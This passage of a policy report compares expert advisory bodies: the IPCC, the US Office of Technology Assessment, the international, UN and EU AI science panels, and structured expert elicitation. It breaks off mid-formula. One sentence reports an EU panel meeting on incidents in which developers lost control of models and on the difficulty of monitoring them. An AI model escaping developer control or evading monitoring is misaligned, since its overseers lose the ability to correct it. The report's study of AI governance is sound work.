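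| Full report | Governments accept it as a whole | In practice very little |
| Summary for Policymakers | Governments approve it line by line, with authors in the room | Any wording, as long as the summary still agrees with the full report |

Governments have the most control at the start and end of the IPCC process. According to *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the process, some governments have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" in report outlines because oil-producing countries wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of warming. The outline still leaves authors plenty of freedom in how they treat each topic.

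IPCC authors must record scientifically valid views that they can't reconcile with the consensus. They give priority to peer-reviewed research. They may use reports from governments and companies if they check the quality themselves. They may not use blogs, social media or personal communications of results. If they rely on an unpublished document, the IPCC has to show it to any reviewer who asks.

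Experts normally get eight weeks to comment on the first draft of an IPCC report, and governments and experts get at least eight more on the second. For the 2014 mitigation report, reviewers submitted more than 38,000 comments. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses, so anyone can see what an oil ministry or a campaign group asked for and what the authors did about it. The approval session is less open, because delegates and authors settle the hardest passages in small groups behind closed doors. Approval requires consensus, so one determined government can block a sentence.

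### Confidence terms

IPCC authors give their main findings a confidence level, from "very low" to "very high", based on the strength of the evidence and how far the research agrees. Where they can estimate a probability, they use terms with fixed meanings: "virtually certain" is at least 99%, "very likely" at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. These definitions stop an oil exporter and an island state from reading the same word differently, although "likely" still covers everything from 66% upwards. It is harder to check how well calibrated the authors are, because many of the statements concern the end of the century.

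Government delegates sometimes challenge the IPCC's confidence ratings. At the 2014 session in Berlin, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), the draft stated with high confidence that more than half of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1750, about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, had occurred in the last 40 years. China asked how this was possible given the large uncertainty about emissions from forests and land. An author explained that the confidence applied to the general claim, not the exact numbers. The final text kept "high confidence", dropped the tonnages and changed "more than half" to "about half". China had an interest in the answer, but its question was reasonable and the new sentence matched the evidence better.

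### The 2010 review

The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date taken from an environmental group's publication that relied on a magazine article. In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), by a committee of twelve under Harold Shapiro of Princeton University, called for a stronger management structure, more openness about how the IPCC chose participants and literature, and more consistent treatment of uncertainty. At the launch the committee described the assessment process as "a success", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by InterAcademy Council* (2010). The committee did not examine the climate science, but the Netherlands Environmental Assessment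 Agency had checked parts of the 2007 report and found its key conclusions unaffected.

Within two years, governments had created an executive committee, tightened the rules on sources outside scientific journals, and adopted a procedure for correcting errors. That procedure covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time, so new evidence can be considered only in a later report.

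The reviewers had also asked for a "rigorous conflict of interest policy" (quoted in IPCC, 2011), which the panel had worked without for more than 20 years. Authors, review editors and senior officials now declare their interests on a confidential form and report changes every year. In its current policy, the IPCC (2024) distinguishes a conflict of interest, where someone could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions, from bias, where someone has strong opinions but nothing to gain. It manages bias by putting people with different views on the same team. This approach would suit AI researchers with well-known public positions, for whom recusal works badly.

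The IPCC is more lenient than EFSA on past ties. It disregards interests that have ended, so a scientist who left an oil company last month and sold the shares has no conflict under its policy. It can also keep an author whose conflict can't be resolved if the author makes a "unique contribution", but it must then publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author. The policy covers the people who produce the reports but not the government delegates who approve the summaries.

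### The dispute over country groups

In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's mitigation report. Governments were due to negotiate a new climate treaty in Paris the following year. The authors' draft showed emissions for each of the World Bank's four income groups of countries. The data showed that emissions had recently levelled off in industrialised countries and grown fast in upper-middle-income ones (Pidcock 2014, *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*).

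The Earth Negotiations Bulletin recorded three days of argument. The authors said that income was the most important determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed, and that four groups separated countries best. Opponents replied that sorting countries by their income in a single year biased the results and left out history, and that treaty negotiators would use whatever the summary contained. David Victor, one of the authors, told Howard (2014), in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*, that Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia were among those objecting. Unable to agree, the meeting deleted three figures, part of a fourth and the related text. Several governments wanted at least to keep references to the chapters where readers could find the data. China, India, Saudi Arabia and others opposed this too, and the two references to income-based chapters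 were also deleted.

Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, publicly criticized the approval process in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken* (Stavins, 2014). By his account, a small group started on his section of the summary at about 11 p.m. on the last Friday, with two hours to find an acceptable text. Nearly all the delegates rejected anything that conflicted with their countries' negotiating positions, and almost 75% of the text was removed. Many of the delegates were treaty negotiators, and he wrote that asking them to approve a critical review of research on their own negotiations "created an irreconcilable conflict of interest". He blamed the procedure rather than the delegates, and stressed that the full report and its longer Technical Summary were unchanged.

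The working group's three co-chairs replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014) that the summary was scientifically credible because the authors had agreed to the final text. That answers a charge that the summary was false, but Stavins had complained about what was left out. Authors can honestly agree that every remaining sentence is true even when material has been removed.

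Three other authors, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha, defended government approval because it gives governments a stake in the findings that they don't have in an ordinary technical report. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Political implications of data presentation* summarises their case. The three wanted scientists and officials to talk earlier and more often. Victor doubted that this would help, since there had been almost no sign of the coming fight in the 38,000 comments. He would have liked a firmer separation between diplomats and scientists but couldn't imagine governments agreeing to one.

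IPCC co-chair Ottmar Edenhofer compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. In the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), he said the real difficulty was that facts and values are entangled. The country groups illustrate this. A chart of recent growth by income group draws attention to China, while a chart of total emissions since 1750 draws attention to Europe and the United States. Both can be accurate, and a statistical argument for one grouping doesn't make it politically neutral. The summary could have included both charts, but leaving them both out was easier under a consensus rule.

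Stavins and Victor were describing the most contested passages of one summary. Mach, Freeman and colleagues compared the drafts and final versions of eight summaries in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (2016), and found that all eight grew, by 17% to 53%. They counted 886 changes in the summary on impacts. Authors had made two-thirds of these before the approval session, in response to written comments, and mostly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. But the section on international cooperation shrank by 66%. Christopher Field, one of the four researchers, had co-chaired the group that wrote the impacts summary, so he was partly judging his own work. A word count also doesn't measure how much a deleted passage mattered. Still, the study suggests that governments remove little overall, and that they do so mostly where findings touch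 on current negotiations.

### The IPCC's record

One interviewee in a study published by the IPCC (2016) called its reports "the equivalent of the King James Bible on climate change". Oil exporters and island states have approved the same sentences, which makes it awkward for any of them to dispute the findings later. Some of those findings were against the interests of governments that approved them. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the statement that warming rises almost in proportion to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, which implies a fixed budget for future emissions. According to *Changing climate change*, the IPCC authors had expected resistance and prepared for it, and the carbon budget was reportedly the last part of the 2013 summary to win approval.

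The process is slow, with each cycle taking six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton scientist who has contributed to several reports, estimates that only 5–10% of the science in each one is new, the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports, and he favours shorter reports on particular subjects. *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, co-written by a former lead author, suggests that repeated rounds of critical comment also push authors to avoid clear statements. A reader can therefore treat an approved summary as a reliable minimum, because its statements have survived hostile reading, but can infer very little from what it omits.

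IPCC assessments are only weakly linked to action. The Berlin summary records that greenhouse gas emissions grew by 2.2% a year between 2000 and 2010, compared with 1.3% a year between 1970 and 2000, despite a growing number of climate policies. Nobody can say how fast they would have grown without the IPCC, and a body that makes no recommendations can't be blamed for what governments choose. But its procedure contributes to the problem, because it let governments cut the material on who emits what and how countries cooperate in 2014, which was probably the most useful material for deciding what to do next. The ozone panels, by comparison, report to the members of a treaty, who regularly vote on new controls.

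### Offering options: the Office of Technology Assessment

Advice without recommendations can still take very different forms. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for scientists. A pure scientist does research without regard to its use. A science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions. An issue advocate argues for one option. An honest broker sets out more options and what would follow from each. Pielke thought that arbiters work well when people share goals and the facts are fairly certain. When people disagree about values or the science is very uncertain, he thought, more facts won't settle the matter and an honest broker is more useful. He also warned about scientists who argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science.

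An arbiter asked about the new AI model would tell officials how much it helps a novice hacker. An honest broker would add that the government could delay the release, allow access only for vetted users, or let it go ahead while software companies get early access to fix weaknesses. The lab and its fiercest critics may both prefer to narrow the choice to releasing the model or not. Whoever draws up the list of options also has influence, because ministers seldom pick an option that nobody mentioned. A group with mixed views should therefore draw it up.

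The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to do this kind of work. Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, according to OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). Congressional committees requested the studies, and staff wrote them with advice from panels that included interested parties, who did not have to agree with one another or approve the result. A typical report compared several courses of action and recommended none. OTA released its reports to Congress and the public at the same time, as The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* describes, so the committee that had asked for a study couldn't suppress it. Over its lifetime the office produced about 750 assessments and other papers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

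Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994 and promised to cut spending, including spending on Congress itself. The next year they ended OTA's funding, despite its reputation for impartiality and its balanced board. This saved $22 million a year and eliminated 200 jobs, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995). The main argument was that other bodies did the same work. Members had raised this worry when they first discussed the office, according to Kunkle's *New Challenge or the Past Revisited* (1995). Some Republicans also resented OTA's sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile-defence plans in the 1980s.

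OTA's neutrality may have made it easier to close. An adviser who makes recommendations can point to the decisions that followed, but OTA could rarely do this. *The Scientist* acknowledges that its reports had a clear effect on Congress only occasionally. OTA also depended on a single legislature for its money, while no one government can close the IPCC.

### When the evidence is private

The IPCC doesn't need to collect its own data because universities and public institutes publish their measurements of temperatures, oceans and ice, and other scientists can repeat the work. Exxon kept its accurate forecasts of warming quiet, but public researchers could study the same atmosphere and reached the same conclusion. An AI lab, by contrast, can prevent outside researchers from studying its model.

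Suppose an AI panel followed the IPCC's rules on sources while assessing whether a new model helps hackers. It could cite the lab's published risk report, since the rules allow company reports, but the panel's authors would have to vouch for the quality of tests they hadn't seen. If an engineer told one of them about a worrying internal result, they couldn't use it, because it would be a personal communication. They could use the internal test records only if the lab let any reviewer who asked see them, including reviewers from rival labs and foreign governments. A lab would have good reasons to refuse, since the records could contain trade secrets and perhaps working attack methods. The panel would end up leaving out the best evidence or accepting it without checking it.

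The confidence scale would cause a subtler problem because it rests partly on how far published studies agree. Outsiders who work from the same public clues can all make the same mistake, as they generally did when they overestimated the computing power behind Claude. A panel that followed the IPCC's method could have reported that overestimate and treated their agreement as evidence for it.

Timing is a further difficulty. Even at the slowest rate in the study that the UN's AI panel cited, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete would grow more than a thousandfold in six years. The panel reports every year, which leaves it less time for review than the IPCC has.

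An IPCC-style assessment could still work well for AI questions with a public record, such as effects on employment, documented misuse, or how well published safety tests predict later behaviour. The Red Book committee's point applies to questions about unreleased models, because reorganizing the assessors does not supply missing data. A panel could at least label each finding with both its confidence level and whether anyone outside the company had checked the evidence.

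## The scientific panels on AI and whose evidence they use

Three expert bodies now assess advanced AI for governments, and all of them depend on evidence that frontier labs largely control. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and Bengio and colleagues published its second edition in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The European Union's Scientific Panel helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and can issue a formal alert about a particular company's model.

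The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set procedures for the first edition of the safety report, and the second edition kept the same basic structure. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) governs the UN panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) governs the EU panel.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
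|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate an advisory panel | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people after an open call; the General Assembly appoints them | The European Commission, after an open call |
| Who can't join | The 2024 procedures bar nobody | UN employees, and more than two people from one country or employer | Employees and contractors of AI providers |
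| Who controls the text | The chair and the writing team | The 40 members, by broad consensus | The members; a formal alert needs a simple majority |
| What evidence it can get | Existing research, plus reviewers' comments | Existing research, plus informal consultation | Existing research, hearings, and company documents if officials agree to request them |
| May it recommend? | No | No | Yes, on enforcing the AI Act |

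### Company staff and shared members

None of the safety report's writers listed a frontier lab as an employer. Companies took part as reviewers, and the acknowledgements name 18 industry organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, alongside about 30 civil-society groups. The writers decided which comments to accept. The report does not include the reviewers' comments, whereas the IPCC publishes every comment with the authors' response.

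The UN resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and to keep doing so after appointment. It doesn't bar anyone for having a conflict. Going by the biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, six of the 40 members hold posts at companies that build or sell AI:

- Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind.
- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta.
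- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft AI lab in Kenya.
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce.
- Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank.
- Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientist.

Several others run or co-founded smaller firms. Nobody on the panel gives OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer.

EFSA would accept none of the six on a panel judging their employers' products, and the EU's AI panel would probably reject them too. The UN gains some practical knowledge by including them, but perhaps less than it seems, because members serve in a personal capacity and a lab researcher who joins still owes the lab confidentiality. The panel therefore takes on the conflict of interest but may not get the private evidence that would justify it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific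 Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed keeping companies at more of a distance, with an industry advisory council, a separate council for civil society, and no more than three experts with industry ties in any working group.

A member's job can also tie them to a government. When the General Assembly voted on the 40 nominees in February 2026, Ukraine abstained and objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

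The EU's rule is stricter, but it applies only during experts' two-year term, when they may not work for a provider of AI systems or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. There is no cooling-off period. Miles Brundage, whose proposal for auditing labs includes one, joined the panel in June 2026, about 19 months after he left OpenAI. EFSA's rule would have made him wait two years. The regulation doesn't ban shareholdings either, but experts must declare any interests, including those of close family, that people might reasonably think compromise them, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

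The regulation also leaves a gap around evaluators. It mentions an expert who has a contract with a provider, but not one whose employer does. The safety report lists Charlotte Stix, now on the EU panel, as working at Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic. This doesn't mean that anyone broke the rule. The panel relies on declarations and on the Commission's power to keep people off particular tasks. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) had argued for avoiding any appearance of a conflict of interest. A rule that strict would probably have excluded several of the people who know most about testing frontier models.

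The panels also share members. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, the EU experts include Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, who also chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. Ten of the EU panel's 60 members, including its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote, advised on or reviewed the 2026 safety report, as did three of the UN panel's 40 members.

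Bengio also founded Mila, the Quebec research institute that runs the safety report's secretariat jointly with the UK AI Security Institute, and is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer kinds of AI. He has warned publicly for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic. None of this breaks the three bodies' rules. He has only one vote in 40 at the UN and one in 60 in the EU, but he has the final say on the safety report. If all three bodies reach the same conclusion, officials should not count it as three independent confirmations.

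### Who controls the wording

Unlike the IPCC, none of the three bodies lets governments approve its text line by line. The safety report's 2024 procedures give the chair the final decision on its scope, writers and wording. Government nominees who disagree with the chair's decision on a passage can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix. For the second edition, the nominees gave "technical feedback only". Governments therefore couldn't remove material from the report the way delegates deleted figures about country groups at the IPCC's 2014 meeting in Berlin.

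The drawback is that governments have less reason to stand behind the result. The 2024 procedures offered an advisory panel seat to every country that attended the Bletchley summit, including the United States, but the second edition doesn't list the United States among the nominating countries. The United States also forced a recorded vote on the UN panel's members, calling the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The vote passed by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. So neither international panel has the clear backing of the government with the most power over the leading labs.

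The chair's control over scope also matters. The second edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm. Bengio and colleagues explain that a narrower report complements the UN's work. That is a reasonable division of labour, but a minister who reads only the safety report will learn much more about bioweapons than about discrimination.

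The UN panel's 40 members control the text of its reports. UN officials don't review or approve the findings, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The members first met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. They plan to consult outside experts more widely before the first comprehensive report, which is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). This process is much faster than the IPCC's and includes correspondingly less checking.

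The UN panel started without agreed procedures. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead, whereas the IPCC's member governments decide its rules on conflicts of interest and preparing reports. In February the United Kingdom urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish what they agreed.

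Five months later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden complained that readers still couldn't tell. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the panel's mandate is to record disagreements as well as consensus. The panel's report instead offers a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. The researchers asked the panel to explain what counts as consensus and to use calibrated terms for confidence.

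The United Nations panel's discussion of jobs shows what stating confidence levels would add. The panel reports that employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show effects close to zero. It concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the studies could also differ in their data or in how they measured exposure to AI. An IPCC author would have had to attach a confidence level to the panel's explanation.

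The report is also less neutral on policy than its mandate suggests. It says of the global South that "Proactive investment is needed". Although most readers would probably agree, this is a recommendation, because it rests on a view about who ought to have AI. The report also suggests that a Global Fund on AI, an idea of the UN Secretary-General, may help to pay for computing power and talent. This is milder, but it favours a proposal by the official who put forward the panel's members. Neither statement does much harm, but a panel that forbids itself recommendations can still present them as findings, and then nobody has to defend the values behind them.

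*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the panel's definition of AI with earlier ones from the OECD and the EU and finds that it obscures the people who design these systems more than the earlier ones do. The panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". The criticism fits the definition better than it fits the whole report. Elsewhere in the report, the panel writes that private firms make many of the decisions on training data, safeguards and release, and, as Salvaggio acknowledges, it traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

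### Money and disclosure at the UN

The General Assembly gave its panel no budget of its own. In the resolution, it asked the Secretary-General to provide staff support from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. The preliminary report acknowledges four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation that eBay's founder set up.

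Tucker and colleagues object that a list of names reveals little. The report gives no amounts, doesn't separate money from help in kind, and states no conditions. It also omits the members' declarations of interests, although the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. They say this isn't evidence of capture. They propose pooled funding, so that no donor's money is tied to a particular output, and a standing committee that can recuse members.

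Their article discloses that Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and that Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

One donor, the Omidyar Network, also has a direct financial link to a frontier lab. It and two other foundations bought a small stake in Anthropic for $5 million in total, and its value has since risen about 30-fold, according to ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI*. That would make the stake worth roughly $150 million. The panel's donor list includes the Omidyar Network but doesn't mention the stake. The stake may have had no effect on the report, but the panel should have disclosed it because the report discusses Anthropic's models.

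In September, Nafeez Ahmed of the British news outlet Byline Times reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (2026) that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Some ties of this kind are easy to trace. For example, LawZero's first donors included Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, both linked to Anthropic.

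The UN's general defence is that members serve in a personal capacity, must disclose their interests, and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. These safeguards could work if officials read the declarations and kept members away from topics where they have a conflict, but neither the resolution nor the preliminary report describes a process for doing that. Outsiders can check this for the EU panel but not for the UN panel, because they can't see the UN members' declarations.

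The influence of the UN's own staff is another concern. The Council on Foreign Relations describes governments as unwilling to hand the panel's secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims, but the office coordinates the secretariat anyway. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the office and the secretariat. This partly exists already, because the people who help with drafting are answerable to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration.

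### What the EU panel can demand

The safety report and the UN panel can only ask labs for information. The EU panel has a legal route to documents that a company has not published, although officials control most of that route.

To request information from a company, the panel member leading a task, called the rapporteur, needs the support of at least a third of the panel, which is 20 people when all 60 seats are filled. The rapporteur must show that the task can't be done without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking account of trade secrets. If it agrees, the Commission can order the company to supply the information. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. It also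 reports its decisions to a board of member states, but the regulation doesn't require it to tell the public.

Only the rapporteur and up to two contributors can read what the company sends. This protects secrets but makes it harder for the panel to judge collectively. The panel can issue a formal warning (a "qualified alert") if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is powerful enough to face the Act's stricter duties. An alert needs a simple majority, or 31 votes out of 60. If the case rests on confidential documents, at least 28 of those 31 people will be voting on material they haven't seen. They would have to trust up to three colleagues, so it matters who they are. The Commission appoints them in consultation with the panel's chair.

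An alert doesn't bind the AI Office. The Office has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the case, which is quick enough to matter for a model about to be released in Europe. Acting could mean demanding documents, testing the model or requiring changes to it, and an alert can also lead the Commission to impose the stricter duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). This division of work follows the Red Book's distinction between risk assessment and risk management.

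The pay rules may weaken the alert system. Members can start work on an alert whenever they like, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. An expert who suspects that the regulator has missed something therefore has to investigate unpaid. To ask for company documents, the expert also needs officials to appoint them as rapporteur.

The panel is too new to have much of a record. The Commission appointed the panel's members on 1 June 2026. It called a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that improve AI. The panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Companies are represented in a separate Advisory Forum, which has one co-chair for commercial members and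 one for the rest. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the panel's chair and vice-chair took part in the forum's November meeting, and that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission can question companies without a request from the panel, so this isn't evidence that the panel's powers work.

### How much of the evidence comes from companies

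The UN panel writes that the companies being evaluated largely design the methods for evaluating safety, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It concludes that without independent testing like that in medicine and aviation, assurance depends largely on "developer goodwill". Bengio and colleagues also rely on company evidence, though how much this matters varies from one finding to the next.

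| Finding | Where the evidence comes from | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks (safety report) | AI companies' security teams | Barely, because the companies hold the usage records |
| Tests of several 2025 models could not rule out that they would help novices develop biological weapons (safety report) | The developers | Only with access to the models without their safeguards |
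| The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026 (UN) | Epoch AI, a research group | Partly, because most of the questions are private |
| 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector (UN) | Surveys of announced models | Yes |
| Young US workers in exposed jobs lost ground, while Danish workers saw little change (UN) | Economists | Yes, with access to payroll or government records |

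The dependence is greatest for the newest models and for misuse, the subjects a government would ask about before a release. It's much weaker for employment and market structure. The rows in the middle of the table are harder to judge. Epoch AI isn't a developer, but it disclosed in early 2025 that OpenAI had paid for its FrontierMath benchmark and could see most of the questions. Tucker and colleagues call such evidence "developer-adjacent", and include the estimated doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. That label may be too broad, since METR, which publishes the best-known such estimate, runs its own tests, though it needs the labs' cooperation to test a model before release.

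Tucker and colleagues argue that a panel can't call developers' self-assessment a weakness and then use it without explaining how the panel corrects for that weakness. The panels often have no better evidence, but they can at least tell readers whose it is. Bengio and colleagues do this when they attribute their finding about cyberattacks to "security analyses by AI companies". The UN panel writes in its executive summary that criminals "have been documented" using AI in cyberattacks, but doesn't say who documented them. Its reference list includes Anthropic's account of a spying campaign that the company says it disrupted.

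flyingpenguin's critical blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI* traces what the UN report says about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model to three sources. Two are Anthropic pages, and the third is a Mozilla blog post by a participant in Glasswing, the Anthropic project that one of those pages announces. Because the sources share an interest in the project, they provide much less support than three unconnected ones would, and readers can't see this from the footnote numbers. The blogger treats the claims as marketing, but the evidence doesn't establish that. A company that reports its own product's dangerous abilities may be telling the truth, and Mozilla's staff had used the model.

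### Waiting for proof

Both international reports describe an "evidence dilemma" in which capabilities improve quickly while evidence about harm arrives slowly. Bengio and colleagues explain that a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. If officials are deciding on the release of a new model that might help hackers, the most convincing evidence would be a record of break-ins that attackers couldn't have managed without it, but that record would exist only after the release.

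Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should want before they regulate. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that AI policy should rest on scientific evidence and help produce it. They suggested monitoring harm after models are released, protecting outside researchers who probe models in good faith, and encouraging companies to test models before release and disclose more about their safety practices.

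In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn about the downside of this approach. They agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that a high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, especially new or hard-to-study ones. They note that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper concludes that AI regulation should first aim to find and study risks, and it lists 15 measures for doing so, such as registering models, requiring outside risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

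The practical proposals overlap a lot, as both papers would have governments require or encourage more testing and disclosure, and neither recommends doing nothing in the meantime. Bommasani and colleagues worry more about policy without a sound basis, while Casper and colleagues worry more that a demand for proof becomes an excuse for inaction. The harder question is who bears the burden of proof while evidence is missing, which matters mainly for measures with large downsides, such as delaying a release. A requirement to report incidents needs little proof, because compliance takes little effort and the reports will show whether it was worthwhile. A ninety-day delay could hold back useful products, including tools that defend against attacks, so it's reasonable to want more proof before requiring one.

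How much evidence to require is a value judgement, and the choice also affects what evidence will exist. If a government may delay a release only when there is strong evidence of danger, a lab has a reason to keep its worrying test results to itself. Tobacco companies were in this position for decades. If the lab instead has to show that its model is acceptably safe, it has a reason to run more tests and publish the reassuring ones, so officials would need to see the full set of results. A heavy burden of proof on the lab also favours large companies that can afford the tests, and it lets critics hold up a release with scenarios that nobody can disprove.

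Bommasani and Casper both belonged to the writing group for the 2026 safety report, which is consistent with the IPCC's practice of putting people with different views on one team. A panel can be useful without settling their dispute. For each serious risk, it could state what evidence is missing, who holds it, and how soon it could become available. Most assessments would report low confidence both when nobody knows the answer yet and when the developer knows but hasn't disclosed it, but the two cases call for different responses. In the second case, the EU panel could ask the AI Office to demand the documents, if 20 members agreed.

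## Structured expert elicitation

The scientific panels on AI review existing research, but an official may need an estimate of something nobody has measured, such as how many more cyberattacks will succeed next year if a lab releases its new model. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting numerical judgements with uncertainty from several experts and combining them. If the official just phoned a few experts, the calls wouldn't show how sure each one was, and the most confident speaker would probably have too much influence. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) traces the procedure to large engineering studies from 1975.

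### From a question to a range

The organisers begin by defining a quantity that somebody can later look up. They ask "How many ransomware attacks on hospitals will the national cybersecurity agency record in the year after the model's release?" rather than "Will the model make cyberattacks worse?" The official also wants to know what that number would be without the release. Experts can estimate both numbers, but only one estimate can ever be checked against a recorded figure.

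Next the organisers choose the experts. For the hospital question they might want people who study malware, people who respond to break-ins and people who test AI models, from several employers. They train the experts on practice questions, mainly because most people give ranges that are too narrow. In an analysis of 33 elicitation studies, Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

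Each expert then works alone and gives three values for each question. The expert chooses them so that the true number has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 5% chance of being above the high value, and an equal chance of being above or below the middle value. The facilitator usually asks for the low and high values first, because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The experts then compare answers, explain their reasons, and revise their own numbers in private.

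Finally, the organisers combine the answers. Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges is simple but can mislead. If one expert expects 10 to 20 attacks and another expects 80 to 90, this method gives 45 to 55, which both think very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities instead gives a wide range that includes both possibilities. Colson and Cooke cite a check of the 33 studies, which found that averaging the ends of the ranges gave answers that failed a standard test of accuracy in 18 of them.

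### Agreeing, averaging or weighting

The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield method, in which experts write down their own ranges and then talk until they agree on one for the group. The facilitator asks what a sensible outsider who had heard the whole discussion would believe. Experts who still disagree can often accept the group's range as a fair description of that outsider's view. The group has to explain its answer, which helps an official who must defend a decision. But a famous lab scientist can sway the other experts, and the published range won't show this.

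The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) also includes a discussion, but the experts don't have to agree. They use it to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, then estimate again, and an analyst averages the second estimates. The average includes a lone dissenter's view, though it also gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one.

In what the mathematician Roger Cooke calls the classical model, experts answer test questions from their own field as well as the real questions. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, and the experts don't. Experts who do well on the test questions get more weight on the real ones.

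Cooke scores each expert on calibration and information. An expert's three values divide the possible answers to a question into four bands: below the low value, from low to middle, from middle to high, and above the high value. A well-calibrated expert should find 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in these bands. The calibration score compares those expected shares, p, with the shares the expert actually got, s, over N test questions:

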